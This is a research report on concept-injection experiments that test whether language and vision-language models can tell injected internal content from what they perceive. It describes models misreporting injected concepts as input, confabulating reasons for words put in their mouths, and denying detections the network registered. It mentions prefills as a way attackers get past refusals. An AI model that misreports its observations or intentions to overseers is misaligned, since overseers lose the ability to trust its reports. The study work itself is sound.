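# When AI agents report internally caused content as something they perceived

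## What it means to mistake internal content for perception

An AI model describing a document, a picture or its surroundings may report something that arose inside the model as something it saw or read. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey added a strong numerical pattern for "dust" to the model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered, "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", although the text it had received did not mention dust.

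The error matters most when someone relies on the agent's report. Companies run models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and report what they found. An overseer, the person or system that uses those reports to supervise the agent, often has no other view of the evidence. An agent that writes "the log shows a failed login" claims that a login failed and cites the log as evidence. If the log shows no such thing, both the claim and the evidence are false. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) describes the same problem in conversation, where a model that cannot tell its own earlier words from the user's may treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied.

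In this report, saying that a model "sees" or "perceives" something means that the model reports it as coming from its input. These words imply nothing about whether AI systems have experiences, a question Lindsey also leaves aside.

### How an experimenter puts a concept into a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations. Within the layers, a step called attention also carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so an answer can draw on a document earlier in the text. After the last layer, the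 model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore uses the same residual stream to read text and to answer questions about what it read.

Anyone with access to the network can change those numbers partway through the computation. To change them in a meaningful direction, an experimenter needs a vector that represents a concept. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activations just before the answer began, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common and leaves a vector for that word. Concept injection means adding this vector to the activations while the model works on something unrelated. It is one use of activation steering, a broader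 method of changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, write the operation as a rule:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer, ‖h‖ is its length, v̂ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and α is the injection strength. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as h. They scale it this way because in Gemma-3-27B, the Google model they rely on most, raw concept vectors grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so a fixed multiple of them would add very different amounts at different layers. Lindsey's strengths, such as 2 or 4, multiply the concept vector itself, so they are not comparable with α.

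After the addition, the later layers receive only the sum. Nothing in it marks which part came from the input and which from the experimenter, although a sum unlike anything ordinary input produces may itself be a clue. Lindsey also points out that the vector for "dust" comes from activations that the written word "dust" produced, so a model that receives it might respond as though it had just received text about dust.

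Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. In Gemma-3-27B, a separate network called the encoder turns the picture into 256 tokens. These come before the tokens of the question, and a 62-layer language model processes them together. Each image token position has its own residual stream, so an experimenter can inject a concept there, where it mixes with the content of the picture. The experimenter can instead inject the concept at the positions where the model generates its answer, in which case it is absent from the model's input.

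A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, sometimes with written reasoning. The movements and the reasoning need separate checks, because either may reflect the camera images while the other does not.

### How people judge where an experience came from

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described the human version of this problem in their 1981 article "Reality Monitoring". People must separate what they perceived from what their own minds produced. In 1993, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (not the Lindsey of the dust experiment) placed reality monitoring within a wider framework called source monitoring, which covers keeping track of where any piece of information came from. A witness who cannot say whether she saw the defendant with a knife or heard about the knife later has a source-monitoring problem. The 1993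 definition of reality monitoring, which Loterre's online scientific vocabulary reproduces in its *reality monitoring* entry, concerns memories. Later researchers have applied the same idea to what a person is currently experiencing, and most injection experiments on models are closer to this later use.

The framework's central claim, set out in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, is that a mental experience typically carries no single feature, tag or label that specifies what it is, and that people attribute it to a source based on its features. Jon Simons, who studies reality monitoring, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society in an interview that people compare an experience with what they expect real and imagined experiences to be like. They expect a memory of a real event to be full of perceptual detail and a memory of an imagined one to contain more traces of their own thinking.

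A person can remember content perfectly and still get its source wrong. An imagined scene with enough perceptual detail will pass for a real one, even when the person is honest and uninjured. Ranjan and colleagues note that in experiments with pairs of words, people mistake imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. Any system that plans by simulating risks taking a simulation for reality. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that this risk arises because imagination is decoupled from the surroundings, which is also what makes it useful for planning, memory and decisions.

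A language model has some cues that people lack. Special markers separate the user's words from the model's own, and a token's position shows whether it belongs to the image or to the answer. But these cues mark positions in the sequence, and if someone injects a concept at an image position, it appears where there is normally only image content.

### Internal activity that people report as perception

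Electrical stimulation of the brain is the closest human counterpart to concept injection. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and a physician can pass a small current through the electrodes. *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, 2014) describes ten such patients, five with electrodes over the right fusiform gyrus and five over the left. This fold on the underside of the brain contains patches that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. Recordings from nine of the patients showed such patches on both sides. The physician asked each patient to attend to a person or object in the room and describe any change. Current flowed for one to three seconds, except in sham trials, which used no current.

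All five patients with electrodes on the right described changes in the face before them. One, in a case that members of the team first published in 2012, told the physician, "You just turned into somebody else, your face metamorphosed." None of the patients with electrodes on the left reported a change in a face. Four described sparkles, coloured balls or lights, and one noticed nothing.

The physician's face did not change, but the patients described the effect of the current as a change in the face. They had consented to the procedure and knew its purpose, so they were presumably describing how the face looked and did not believe it had actually changed. A model's one-line answer seldom gives enough detail to distinguish appearance from belief in this way.

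Electrical stimulation of the brain can also make people see things that are not there. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated the face area of a single patient who was looking at objects. The patient reported an illusory face whatever the object was, and no change in the object itself. In *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, however, subjects rarely detected stimulation of the face area, and when they did perceive something from such areas, they saw simple shapes and colours, never a face. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, patients reported distorted faces under real current and not under sham current, but only at some of the sites that responded selectively to faces. The researchers call this part of their evidence anecdotal because equipment and clinical time limited the controls.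 Stimulation can evidently produce the effect in some people at some sites, but knowing that a site responds to faces is not enough to predict it.

In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) tested online whether people mistake imagined patterns for real ones. Participants looked at moving visual noise, imagined a striped pattern tilted to the left or right, and rated the vividness of the image from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a real pattern gradually appeared in the noise until it was just detectable. It had either the tilt they were imagining or the perpendicular one. The participants then said whether a pattern had been on the screen. Each person was asked only once, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

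The researchers designed the experiment to decide between three accounts, which they wrote as equations. In the equations, X is the signal from the screen, V is the signal from imagination and α is a weight.

- If the brain keeps the signals separate, the strength of the percept is P = X, and imagery makes no difference to it.
- If the brain discounts whatever it intended to imagine, P = αX − V, and a matching real pattern becomes harder to notice.
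- If the signals mix, P = V + αX, and the vividness that people report reflects the same sum.

On each account a person judges the pattern real when P exceeds a threshold, the reality threshold.

After exclusions, 272 participants remained. Of those who saw a pattern that matched their imagery, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% of those whose pattern did not match. Within the matching group, people who answered "real" also rated their imagery higher, averaging 3.12 compared with 2.16 for the others. Mixing predicts both results, while separation predicts neither and discounting predicts the reverse.

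In a second experiment, no pattern appeared on the last trial, but 40 of 339 participants reported one. The researchers had aimed to recruit 40 people who made this mistake, so the difference in vividness is more informative than the count. Vividness averaged 2.8 among those who made the mistake and 2.29 among the rest.

Vividness is probably not the only factor. *Imagery* points out that people can imagine vivid but impossible objects, and can sometimes summon an image and move it around in ways reality does not permit. Any measure of strength would then have to include plausibility, fidelity and control. Dijkstra and Fleming also expect the threshold to shift with circumstances, and offer this as one explanation of a famous 1910 experiment. Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects onto it, and none of them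 noticed the pictures. Projected images were rare then, so imagination may have seemed the only possible cause of what they saw.

The mixing equation has the same form as the injection rule, since both add something from outside to something from inside, and later stages work with the total. The dust example also fits, because Opus 4.1 reported a thought about dust at a moderate strength and a speck at a high one. But the likeness is only formal. Lindsey compares the effect of high strengths, where the concept takes over the answer, to brain damage, and at still higher strengths the text often becomes garbled. A model in that state may be failing at the task altogether, without comparing any signal against a threshold.

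### The reports a model can give

After an injection, a model's answer can take four forms. A fifth kind of report, the reverse error, needs no injection at all.

| Report | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named as internal | An injected thought and the right concept | Lindsey injected "dust" at moderate strength, and Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about dust |
| Reported as perceived | The concept as part of the input or surroundings | At high strength, the same concept became a speck of dust |
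| Denied | No injected thought | After an injection of "ocean", a model detected no thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed" |
| Noticed but misnamed | An injected thought and a wrong concept | Qwen3-VL-8B reported most of the injections that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made but seldom named the concept |
| Reverse error | Perceived content, or an association with it, as an injected thought | Gemma-3-27B received a picture of an apple and no injection, and reported the injected thought "temptation" |

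Source misattribution is the general name for reporting content under the wrong source. It covers content reported as perceived and also the reverse error.

A denial is hard to interpret because the injection may have been too weak to register, or it may have shaped the answer without appearing in the report, as the calm ocean example suggests. Lindsey adds that a model might register the concept internally while another tendency, such as refusing, keeps it out of the answer.

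Even a correct report may contain confabulation, a fluent explanation that does not rest on the real cause and involves no intent to deceive. Opus 4.1 wrote that dust felt "artificially prominent" in its processing, but the experiment can confirm only that the model detected an injection and named the right concept. When Lindsey injected random vectors, or concept vectors with their signs reversed, Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought and named things such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". Those vectors have no known meaning, so no one can check the answers. Lindsey suspects that the model confabulated the names but allows that it may have genuinely detected the injections.

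One answer can also fall under two headings, if the model names dust as an injected thought and also lists it among the things in the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore ask the model on every trial what the main visible object is, whether someone injected a thought, and what that thought was. They count a trial as a success, or clean identification, only if the model reports the injection, names the right concept and does not also give that concept as the visible object.

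The apple example is more complicated than it looks in the table. The apple was in the picture, but "temptation" was an association the model supplied, so calling it a thought was partly right. The claim that an experimenter had put it there was false. Perky's participants made a plainer version of the reverse error when they mistook a picture on the wall for their own imagery.

### Three causes to keep apart

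A model's report of what it observed can include false content from its activations, its input or its expectations. The resulting reports may read alike, but each source of error needs a different remedy.

Changing a model's activations leaves the input intact, so anyone can check the document or photograph and confirm that the content is absent, and the fault lies in the processing. Researchers make such changes deliberately, and an attacker who controlled the machine running the model could also make them.

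If someone instead swaps the photograph before it reaches the model, and the model accurately describes the replacement, it has made no mistake about the source of its description, although an overseer who holds the original photograph will think it has. Changing the input is also a way to test a report. If the description stays the same after someone changes or removes the picture, it did not come from the picture.

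Expectations need no outside intervention. Training and context make some content likely, and a model may report the likely thing as the observed thing. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, allow for this in their formal description of an agent, where each new observation is

oₜ₊₁ = Z(sₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ)

In this expression, s is the true state of the surroundings, a is the action the agent has just taken, and b is its belief state, or what it believed about the surroundings before it looked. Because the observation depends on b, two agents in front of the same door can record different observations if only one of them expected it to be open. Lin and colleagues divide hallucinations into five types (perception, reasoning, execution, memory and communication) and warn that an error at one step can spread and accumulate through later ones.

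The causes can also act together. In an injection experiment, the model is told that someone may implant thoughts, which creates an expectation. With one rewording of the instructions, Gemma-3-27B reported injected thoughts for most pictures although nobody had injected any. Injection may also produce the same kind of mistake that expectation produces on its own. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that injected concepts can cause a model to describe objects that are not in the image when it captions ordinary photographs, an error called object hallucination. It is still unknown whether hallucinations that occur without injection arise through the same mechanism.

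## Injecting a known concept into a text model and reading its report

Lindsey's experiments on Claude models use only text, so if an answer mentions an injected concept that the text does not contain, the injection almost certainly caused the mention. Several later studies reuse his procedure.

### The procedure

Lindsey used the "Tell me about" recipe to make concept vectors for 50 randomly selected words, including "dust", "poetry", "bread" and "amphitheaters". The average he subtracted came from 100 other words, such as "desks", "fog" and "patience".

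In the short scripted conversation that follows, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so on half of the trials, with the other half as controls. The model's reply, "Ok.", is also scripted. The researcher then announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey added the concept vector at every token from the line break before that question until the end of the answer. He added it in the same layer he had taken it from, with a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and collected 100 tokens of each answer. Control trials used the same conversation with no vector.

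Because the injection continues during the answer, it can both change how the network processes the question and push each new word of the answer towards the concept. The grading rules are meant to separate these effects. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded each answer and passed it only if it was coherent, said yes, and named the right concept or a close relative. The claim to have noticed a thought also had to come before or with the concept word. An answer that opens with "dust" fails, because the model could have written the word under the vector's influence and then inferred from its own text that someone had injected it.

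The grading instructions also reject an answer such as "Yes, I detect a cat", because it suggests that the model is detecting a cat and not a thought about one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up to Lindsey's work, applies the same rule. The rule keeps perceptual claims out of the success rate, but the grader has no separate category for them. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how often a text model reports an injected concept as something present, as in the speck of dust example.

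### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria.

- Accuracy: the description is true. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails here.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model can truthfully call itself a transformer because training taught it to, without drawing on anything in its current activations.
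- Internality: the influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that someone has steered towards one subject may remark, after a few sentences, that it keeps returning to that subject, but any reader of the text could say the same.
- Metacognitive representation: the network represents the fact that it is in the state, and does so before or while it produces the report.

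Lindsey explains the need for the last criterion with a thought experiment. Suppose someone stimulates neurons that make a model write "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any answer, and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true, but the network may not have registered a thought about love until the word appeared.

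The injection test addresses grounding by comparing trials that differ only in the vector, and internality by requiring the claim of detection to come first. It offers only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. A tendency to write "love" does not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked about unusual thoughts. A model that answers "yes" after injections and "no" in control trials has therefore presumably registered something about its own state, perhaps only that the state does not fit the context. Lindsey calls the lack of direct evidence an important limitation, and other researchers dispute how much a "yes" shows.

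### How often the models succeeded

At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 met the grading criteria on about 20% of trials. The production models, the versions Anthropic offers to customers, never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well.

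Both figures are uncertain. A rate of 20% over 50 trials has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and picking the best of many combinations of layer and strength tends to inflate the result. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Still, the gap between 20% and 3% is too wide for chance to explain. A variant of the prompt gave a similar detection rate, 18% of 50 trials. In that version, the model could talk about any concept if it had detected nothing, so it didn't have to claim an injected thought to mention the concept.

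Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply make a model agree with whatever someone asks it. He injected them while Opus 4.1 answered 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia or whether the model is human. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often.

Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and less well with famous people, countries, verbs and concrete nouns. Concrete nouns are also the concepts that a model could most easily mistake for an object in front of it, so the average across categories may overstate performance in that case.

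Training mattered at least as much. Lindsey tested nine production models, and apart from the two best performers, success did not closely follow general ability. He also tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They often reported injected thoughts in control trials, where nothing had been injected, and none had more correct identifications than false alarms. Some "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, also had many false alarms. A model's reports of injected thoughts are therefore little evidence that it detects them unless it also makes no such reports in control trials.

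All of these models had first read an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. Only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had identified the concept. One described "a persistent sensory quality like architectural spaces" after an injection of "amphitheaters". An agent at work gets no warning that someone may have altered its activations, so this prompt is closer to real use than the one with the explanation. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), which tried injections with several prompt formats, likewise finds the effect narrow and sensitive to the prompt.

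### How the report changes with strength

When the injection is weak, the model usually reports no injected thought, just as in a control trial. Weak injection cannot explain every miss, because the model fails to report some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others.

The successful reports appear at moderate strengths, though many are tentative about the source. After an injection of "secrecy", Opus 4.1 reported a possible thought about concealment or privacy, then said this might only be its own reflection on the task. It named poetry correctly and expressed the same doubt. Other answers use sensory language. With "constellations", the model described Orion and the Big Dipper as "appearing vividly in my processing". Without "in my processing", this would be a claim about the sky.

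At high strengths, the injected concept dominates the model's response. Opus 4.1 reported a speck of dust instead of a thought about dust, as it had at a lower strength. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as though it could eat. It could identify "poetry" at strength 2, but at a high strength it called poetry "a living breath" and didn't answer the question.

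The speck of dust, vegetables and poetry answers all came from the same treatment, but only in the first did the model claim to observe something. A simpler explanation than a failure of reality monitoring covers all three. A strong vector makes the model more likely to write about the vector's concept, and the question influences what it writes. If the question asks what the model detects and the vector strongly favours dust, the model could easily report a faint speck. On this explanation, the model made a perceptual claim without judging where the dust came from. The overseer who reads the report is misled either way, but a remedy that improves a model's judgement of sources would not help if the model made no such judgement.

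The layer of the injection matters as well as its strength. When Lindsey injected concepts in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting any thought, or noticed it only after writing the word. With "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", stopped to say that this was odd, and reported the injection. This report was correct, but it fails the internality criterion because the model could have inferred the injection from its own sentence.

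### Denials that contain the concept

In its answer about the calm ocean, the model denied an injection that its own words revealed, so an overseer who recorded only the yes or no would wrongly group it with the trials in which the injection had no effect. An experiment on another model supports Lindsey's suggestion that something else in the network can mask a detection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters. By default the model denied the injections. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They found clear signs of detection in the residual stream, but these signs grew weaker in the final layers, before the model chose its words.

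The researchers also gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6%. False positives should have risen much more if the document had merely made the model readier to say yes. The model also became better at naming which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Mutual information, which here measures how much the named concept reveals about the injected one, rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect naming of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so many answers were still wrong.

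Nobody has shown that the ocean denial had the same cause, since Lindsey did not look for a suppressed signal in that trial. But the Qwen result shows that a denial can fail to reflect what the network has registered, and that changing the context can be enough to turn the denial into a report.

### Telling a thought from a line of text

Lindsey tested whether a model mistakes an injected concept for part of the text it was given. He injected an unrelated concept, such as "bread", only at the tokens of a short sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." In one prompt he asked the model what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in a separate prompt he asked it to repeat the sentence. In both, he told it to answer immediately.

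To score the named word, Sonnet 4 picked the closest match from ten words, including the injected concept, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. To score the copy, Lindsey checked whether it reproduced the whole sentence, ignoring capitalization. For each pair of sentence and concept, a model passed only if it succeeded at both tasks.

Across 50 pairs, every model Lindsey tested scored well above chance at its best layer and strength, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In Opus 4.1 the effect peaked at the same layer as detection, about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey noticed that the Opus models performed much worse when "Answer immediately" was removed from the prompt. He treats the above-chance result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

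The test shows that an injected concept can influence one answer while the model can still use the original text for another, so injection doesn't always overwrite the sentence or insert a word into every reading of it. Lindsey suggests that the two prompts engage different attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Heads in early layers may retrieve the written words, while heads in later layers retrieve more abstract content.

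That explanation also limits what the result shows about source monitoring. The layers before the injection point process the original sentence unaltered, so a model can copy it correctly through a route the injection never reached. Each prompt also tells the model which kind of content to report, so the model never has to decide whether the concept of bread came from the sentence. A harder test would be to ask the model whether the sentence mentioned bread, or to ask for a description of the scene, where the model could add a plausible extra detail. Experiments with images come closer to this by asking about the visible object and the injected thought on the same trial.

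Ordinary prompts, like injection, can give a model internal content that its written output does not reveal. Lindsey told models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched that word's vector. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and most represented it above baseline even when told not to. In Opus 4.1 the word's representation had faded to baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it was still present there. Unlike an injected concept, the word appeared in the prompt.

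### Words put in the model's mouth

Many systems let a user write part of the model's reply, called a prefill. Attackers use prefills to start a model on an answer it would otherwise refuse to give. The model then also has to determine whether it produced the words that appear under its name.

Lindsey gave models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random word as their answer. He then asked whether the word was intentional or an accident. Models typically responded, correctly, that they had not intended it.

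He repeated the test with one change, injecting the vector for the prefilled word at the tokens of the sentence that came before it. Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as its own and to explain how it had come to mind. In one of his two published examples, the explanation for "bread" was so strained that the model backed away from it. In the other, the model found a plausible link and stood by it. These are unusually clear cases of confabulation because the experimenter put the word there himself and so knows why it is there.

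Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Lindsey counted how often the model disowned the answer. A claim of intent followed by a retreat, as in the bread example, did not count as disowning it. He included several checks:

- He injected an unrelated word's vector at the same place, to see whether any disturbance would do.
- He injected the matching vector after the prefill, on the question about intent, to see whether the concept only had to be present when the model answered.
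- He asked the model to copy the sentence under the same injection, to make sure it could still read the text.

Injecting the matching concept before the word significantly reduced denials within a certain range of layers. Injecting it afterwards had no similar effect. Since the text was identical with and without the injection, a model that judged its intentions only by rereading the text would have answered the same way in both cases. Lindsey concludes that the model also uses its earlier activations, which normally hold a prediction of what it is about to say. By changing that stored prediction, he changed the model's account of what it had meant to do. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other models also showed it.

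This error is the reverse of the one in the speck of dust case, because here the model accepts a word from outside as its own. In Opus 4.1, the layer most effective at producing the error was slightly past the halfway point. The layer two thirds of the way through, which was best for detecting injections and for separating thoughts from text, had no useful effect. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model uses several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect its internal states. If he is right, a model that reliably notices injected thoughts could still be wrong about which of its past words it intended.

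The prefill test shows that altered activations can change a model's judgement of its own earlier output and lead it to offer an explanation for the new judgement. An agent asked whether it meant to delete a file is making the same kind of judgement, so the log of what the user, the software and the model each wrote is better evidence than its answer.

### Later Claude models

Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of December 2026, no success rate on his yes-or-no detection test appears to be public for that model or any later Claude model, so people outside Anthropic can't tell whether the rate has risen above 20%.

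The nearest published evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments mainly on Sonnet 4.5. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and prefilled the start of its answer with a claim to have detected one. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could name the concept, not whether it could detect one. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When the researchers injected a concept throughout the user's message, the model named that concept in most trials.

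This design improves on Lindsey's in that the injection stopped before the answer began. The vector for "lightning" led the model to name lightning where the answer called for a concept, but not earlier, as a constant push towards the word probably would have. But an answer that already states that the model detected a thought leaves no room for denial, so the result does not show how often Sonnet 4.5 would notice an injection unprompted.

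Gurnee and colleagues also examined which part of a concept vector makes it reportable. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they estimated a direction in the activations that, averaged over a thousand text samples, makes the model more likely to write that token immediately or later. They then split each concept vector, made with Lindsey's "Tell me about" recipe, into a part that a few of these directions could reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers rescaled both parts to the same size and injected them separately, the model named the concept correctly nearly as often with the reproducible part as with the token directions themselves. It rarely named the concept correctly with the remainder, even at several times the strength.

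Most of what Lindsey added to the activations may therefore have contributed little to the reports he was measuring. If the same holds for Opus 4.1, raising the strength to make a concept reportable also adds a lot of other activity, which might help explain why the range of strengths between no report and breakdown is so narrow. Nobody has yet tested that explanation.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment from the same research in which Claude misreported its input. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

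Here the model attributed to the text a property that came from the intervention, and nothing in how it handled the text suggested a problem. So if a model can copy a sentence exactly, as Lindsey's test of thoughts and text required, that is weak evidence that it would describe the sentence correctly.

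## Control conditions that show what a report of injection rests on

When a model correctly answers that someone injected a thought, the answer may rest on any of three things:

- Knowledge of an internal change: the network has registered that something altered its activations, and the report draws on that.
- A sense that something is unusual: the network has registered that its state does not fit the context, whatever the cause. Because the prompt talks about injected thoughts, the model reports the oddity as one.
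- A shift towards "yes": the added vector happens to make "yes" more likely, and the model becomes readier to agree with almost any question.

Lindsey's detection test cannot distinguish between these accounts, because each predicts more "yes" answers after injections than in control trials. Researchers have since added conditions in which the accounts predict different answers.

| Condition | Knowledge of an internal change | Sense that something is unusual | Shift towards "yes" |
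|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, then an unrelated question whose answer is no | No | No | More often yes |
| Injection, then an absurd claim about someone else | No | No | More often yes |
| Injection, then a claim that the researcher gave the model hands | No | Possibly yes | More often yes |
| Injection into one of ten sentences, then a question about which one | The right sentence | The right sentence | A guess |
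| Injection of a random vector | Yes | Yes, if it disturbs the network enough | Depends on the vector |
| No injection, but a prompt that pushes a concept | No | Yes | No clear prediction |

Only one control, the prompt that pushes a concept, clearly distinguishes knowing about an internal change from sensing that something is unusual. Most of the other conditions test for a shift towards answering "yes".

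### Unrelated questions and absurd claims

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the shift towards "yes" in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, by comparing its scores for "YES" and "NO" as the next word. They injected a concept at one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. Without an injection, "NO" scored 3.96 points higher than "YES". The strongest injection at the first layer moved the balance 3.19 points towards "YES". The model's accuracy at this setting was 97.3%, by a measure that allows for its initial preference for "NO".

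The researchers then made the same injections and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The balance between "YES" and "NO" moved 3.22 points towards "YES". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, this shift was almost identical to the shift on the question about injection, with a correlation of 0.999. A general shift towards "yes" therefore explains the whole effect in this model, and on average it was too small to change the answer from "NO".

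Larger models mostly pass this check, as Opus 4.1 did in Lindsey's version. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) put 20 such questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, with 15,000 injected trials per model. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruit in 22.7% of trials, and in 11.2% Llama said that snakes have eyelids. Every other rate stayed below 3%, excluding the few questions that the models already answered "yes" without an injection.

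However, questions with firm answers may be too easy a control. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into their Qwen model, its answers to plain factual questions barely changed. Its answers to questions it often gets wrong shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts they shifted more than its answers to the question about injection. An injection can apparently shift an answer that the model is unsure of, and the model may well be unsure when asked about its own activations.

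Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote controls that resemble the injection prompt more closely. In one, the researcher claims that on half of the trials he gives the model hands it can feel, and asks whether it has them now. In another, the prompt says that Donald Trump injects thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, and the model must say whether he is doing so now. With an injection at one combination of layer and strength, Qwen said it had hands in 29% of coherent answers and said yes to the cow question in 16.3%. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly. It reported injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either control, roughly 30–60% of the time in the layers they compared. The question format combined with an injection produces a fair number of false "yes" answers, but too few to account for all the reports of injected thoughts.

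The claim about hands is harder to interpret than the claim about the cow. A model that has just read that the researcher can switch on a feeling of hands might reasonably take anything odd it detects to be that feeling, but this doesn't explain the claim about the cow.

At many layers, an injected model was about as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At other layers, it said this about itself much more often, which Lederman and Mahowald first took as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They withdrew that interpretation after testing new prompts. The original prompt about another model had been much longer, and equally long prompts about the model itself produced equally low rates. Prompt length had apparently caused much of the difference.

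### Random vectors and the search for the injected sentence

A random vector tests whether any disturbance of a given size is enough to produce a report. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment with a Qwen model, random noise of the same length as the concept vectors hardly changed the answer. But vectors of the same length can affect the model by different amounts. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, rescaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the concept vector did, which makes the comparison fairer.

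Injecting a random vector as a control reveals little about the source of a model's report. If the model says "yes" after the injection, as Opus 4.1 sometimes did, it is right that someone injected something. But it could give that answer because it knows of an internal change or because it merely senses something unusual.

When a model is asked where an injection happened, a tendency to answer "yes" cannot help it. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten short sentences, injected a concept at one of them, and asked for its number. They varied the target across all ten sentences, so favoring a particular number could not help either. At the best setting, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could therefore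 locate the injection even though its yes-or-no answers contained no usable information.

The model could identify which sentence had received the injection only when the injection came in the first few of its 32 layers. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention towards that sentence. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the general mechanisms that process ordinary content rather than to a special circuit for introspection.

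The result rules out a shift towards "yes" in this task, but it fits very well with the model noticing something unusual. A vector added at layer 2 enters the computation almost where the words do, so the affected sentence may have stood out as a sentence with a stray word would. A test in which one sentence receives a vector and another a misplaced word would show whether the model can tell them apart.

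### Noticing a disturbance and naming an apple

If a model's report of an injection drew on knowledge of the injected content, the model should usually be able to name that content. Lederman and Mahowald tested this with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama-3.1-405B in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of answers at any layer. Qwen reported no thoughts in 30 control trials, and Llama reported none in 50.

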